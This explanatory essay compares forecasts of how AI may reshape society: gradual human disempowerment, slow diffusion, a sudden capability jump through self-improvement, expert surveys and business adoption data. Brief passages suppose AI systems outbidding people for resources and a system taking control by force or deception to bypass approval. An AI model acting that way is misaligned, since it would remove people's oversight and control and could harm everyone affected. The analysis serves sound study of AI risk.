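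Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people closely involved in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. The winner can then spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favour further automation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments could simply step in to protect workers, because the same pressures would act on them.

People might not feel poorer while this happened. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, but they control a much smaller share of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. They argue that this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent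 it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that these feedback loops all run in one direction. Real societies contain conflict, and people who are losing power organise to resist. The belief that powerful AI is near could also cause political upheaval before the technology arrives, just as customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

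This shows that the disempowerment forecast is incomplete, but not that resistance would succeed. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposing forces would be. Some conflicts could also speed up delegation, for example if a government automates its army because it fears a rival's automated army.

Many people have resisted the use of AI in decisions so far. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and thousands of job applicants joined the case against Workday. But the FAA expanded SMART over objections from members of Congress, and the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini over objections from staff. All these institutions still depend heavily on people, so none of these cases tests whether institutions would neglect people they no longer needed. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison because they depend less on their people, though even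 they need soldiers and officials.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which transformed industry slowly. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still had little visible effect on productivity. Factories gained much from electric power only after their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how people worked. Their argument has four main premises:

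1. AI affects society when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it. In between, companies have to build products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
2. Faster invention does little to speed up these later steps.
3. The steps are especially slow where mistakes are costly, because of regulation and the difficulty of testing.
4. People can keep control by means other than approving every decision, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs.

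To support the third premise, they cite their own list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe software from the health records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

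On the fourth, they agree with critics that human approval of every decision tends to become a formality or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI. People in that role could still delegate a great deal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI.

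*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It also argues that the most important adopters are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, which may be much less cautious than hospitals.

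Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such statistics reveal little about risky uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the surveys measured different things, and both surveys are now old.

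Aviation and driverless taxis mostly support the slow view. Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to certify safety-critical neural networks, and Waymo has expanded in stages. The guide uses air traffic control as an example of an institution stuck with old technology. SMART's quick nationwide expansion is a partial exception, but the software only gives advice.

Government and the military fit the faster view better. DOGE cut grants based on ChatGPT's labels, and the military used Maven to help prepare targets for a war. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Adoption seems slow where an independent regulator has to approve a system first, and can be very fast where the agency using the software also judges it.

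### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a sudden jump

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, debated the speed of its progress with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that designing AI is a mental task, so a capable enough AI could improve its own design, become a better designer, and improve itself again. He also noted that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans built cities and developed science. He concluded that one project might get far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks.

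He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each unit of improvement makes k further units possible. If k is below 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

One unit of improvement grows to 2 if k is 0.5 and to 10 if k is 0.9, so a small change in k can have a large effect. If k reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something else runs out. But the formula doesn't include time. If each round needs a year of experiments or a new data centre, even unlimited improvement will be slow.

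Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations in many places, which companies copy and sell to each other. For one team to take over, its system would have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined. He thought the economy might one day double in about a month, but with many participants growing together.

The AI Futures Project's forecast falls between the two. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor, its members say progress will be continuous but accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan assumes a verified agreement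 between the United States and China, and even with the delay, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise forecasts that general AI will dissolve human institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that improving an AI's design can't remove external limits, such as laws and the time experiments take. They concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

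OpenAI's agents have quickly become better at research tasks, but several companies have made similar progress, as Hanson would expect. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because the jump he predicts would come after AI passed a threshold, so earlier trends would not show it. The history of certification is also weak evidence against him. A more capable model would still need approval to land an airliner, but a system that could take control by force or deception could bypass approval.

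### What surveys and forecasting platforms predict

The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is useful history because it covered transformation by many narrow systems. It defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could together do half of all paid tasks within 10 years, by 2028. The uncertainty was large, since the same respondent gave a 10% chance of this within five years and a 90% chance within 28.5 years.

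Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 indicated that at least one of its scenarios would never happen. People at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner than those at the two general conferences, so the choice of experts affected the result. The questions covered only what AI could feasibly do, not what employers would let it do.

Wording can matter even more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey by Grace and others in which the median forecast was 45 years for human-level machine intelligence but 120 years for AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although the two were meant to be logically equivalent.

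Newer forecasts differ just as widely. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed two main questions on general AI in July 2026, each with about 1,800 forecasters or more. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

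| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI systems can together do half of paid tasks | 2028 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI systems can together do 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including a conversation test, a maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
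| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The institute's dates apply only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians from a panel can't be multiplied exactly. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

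The later Metaculus date and the expert median are 18 years apart partly because they use different definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters choose milestones that are easy to judge, such as exam scores, and so learn little about real work. They cite another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

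None of these forecasts covers how many decisions people will hand over to AI, which depends on more than how general its abilities are. Phalanx has been able to fire without approval since 1980 despite having almost no general ability, and a model that met every definition in the table might still be allowed only to give advice.

### What business adoption figures leave out

The share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to US Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). If that rate of half a percentage point a month continued, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031.

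The date is very uncertain. Both percentages are rounded, so the true rise could be from 3 to 5 points, which would put the halfway mark between early 2030 and late 2032. New technologies also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then faster. The simplest such curve through the same two figures reaches 50% in late 2029.

More importantly, the count doesn't measure how much authority firms give AI. Suppose one bank uses software to advise on 10,000 loans a month, but its officers make every decision. Another bank lets the same software decide 8,000 loans a month without review. The Census Bureau would count each bank as one firm using AI. If the first bank adopted the second bank's arrangement, the national figure wouldn't change.

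The figure also does not show how much a firm uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Hours of use can also be a misleading measure, as the AI Futures Project points out, because an official might need only one short chatbot session to set a tariff. To measure delegation, surveys would have to ask which decisions take effect without review, and how much money or how many people each decision affects.

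### Signs that would favour each forecast

Some developments would support one position more than the others, though none would settle the matter alone.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals take over | Targets keep improving while independent checks get worse, and new targets fail in the same way | Organisations find bad targets quickly and fix them |
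| Institutions stop needing people | Workers' share of income falls far below 60%, and governments become less responsive to voters | AI does much more of the work, but workers' income share and political influence hold up |
| Adoption stays slow and people keep control | High-stakes uses expand in stages, and reviewers or auditors catch most planted errors | Hospitals, courts or agencies quickly give AI final authority over serious decisions |
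| Capability jumps suddenly | One laboratory pulls far ahead within weeks, without a matching increase in staff or computing power | AI automates most AI research, but rival laboratories stay close together |

A fall in workers' share of income would be ambiguous evidence for Kulveit's argument, since ordinary automation or weaker trade unions could cause it too. The argument also requires governments and companies to start neglecting people they no longer depend on. Evidence for a sudden jump, by contrast, might arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

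Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A test of persuasion would need to involve people with something serious at stake. Getting them to give up a small bonus to charity would not be enough, because many people donate willingly.

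Both authors also helped write a paper that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). If accuracy kept rising while reliability lagged, companies would have good reason to keep limiting what agents may do alone. If reliability caught up and hospitals, banks and agencies were still slow to adopt AI agents, that would be stronger evidence that institutions, rather than technical weaknesses, were limiting adoption.
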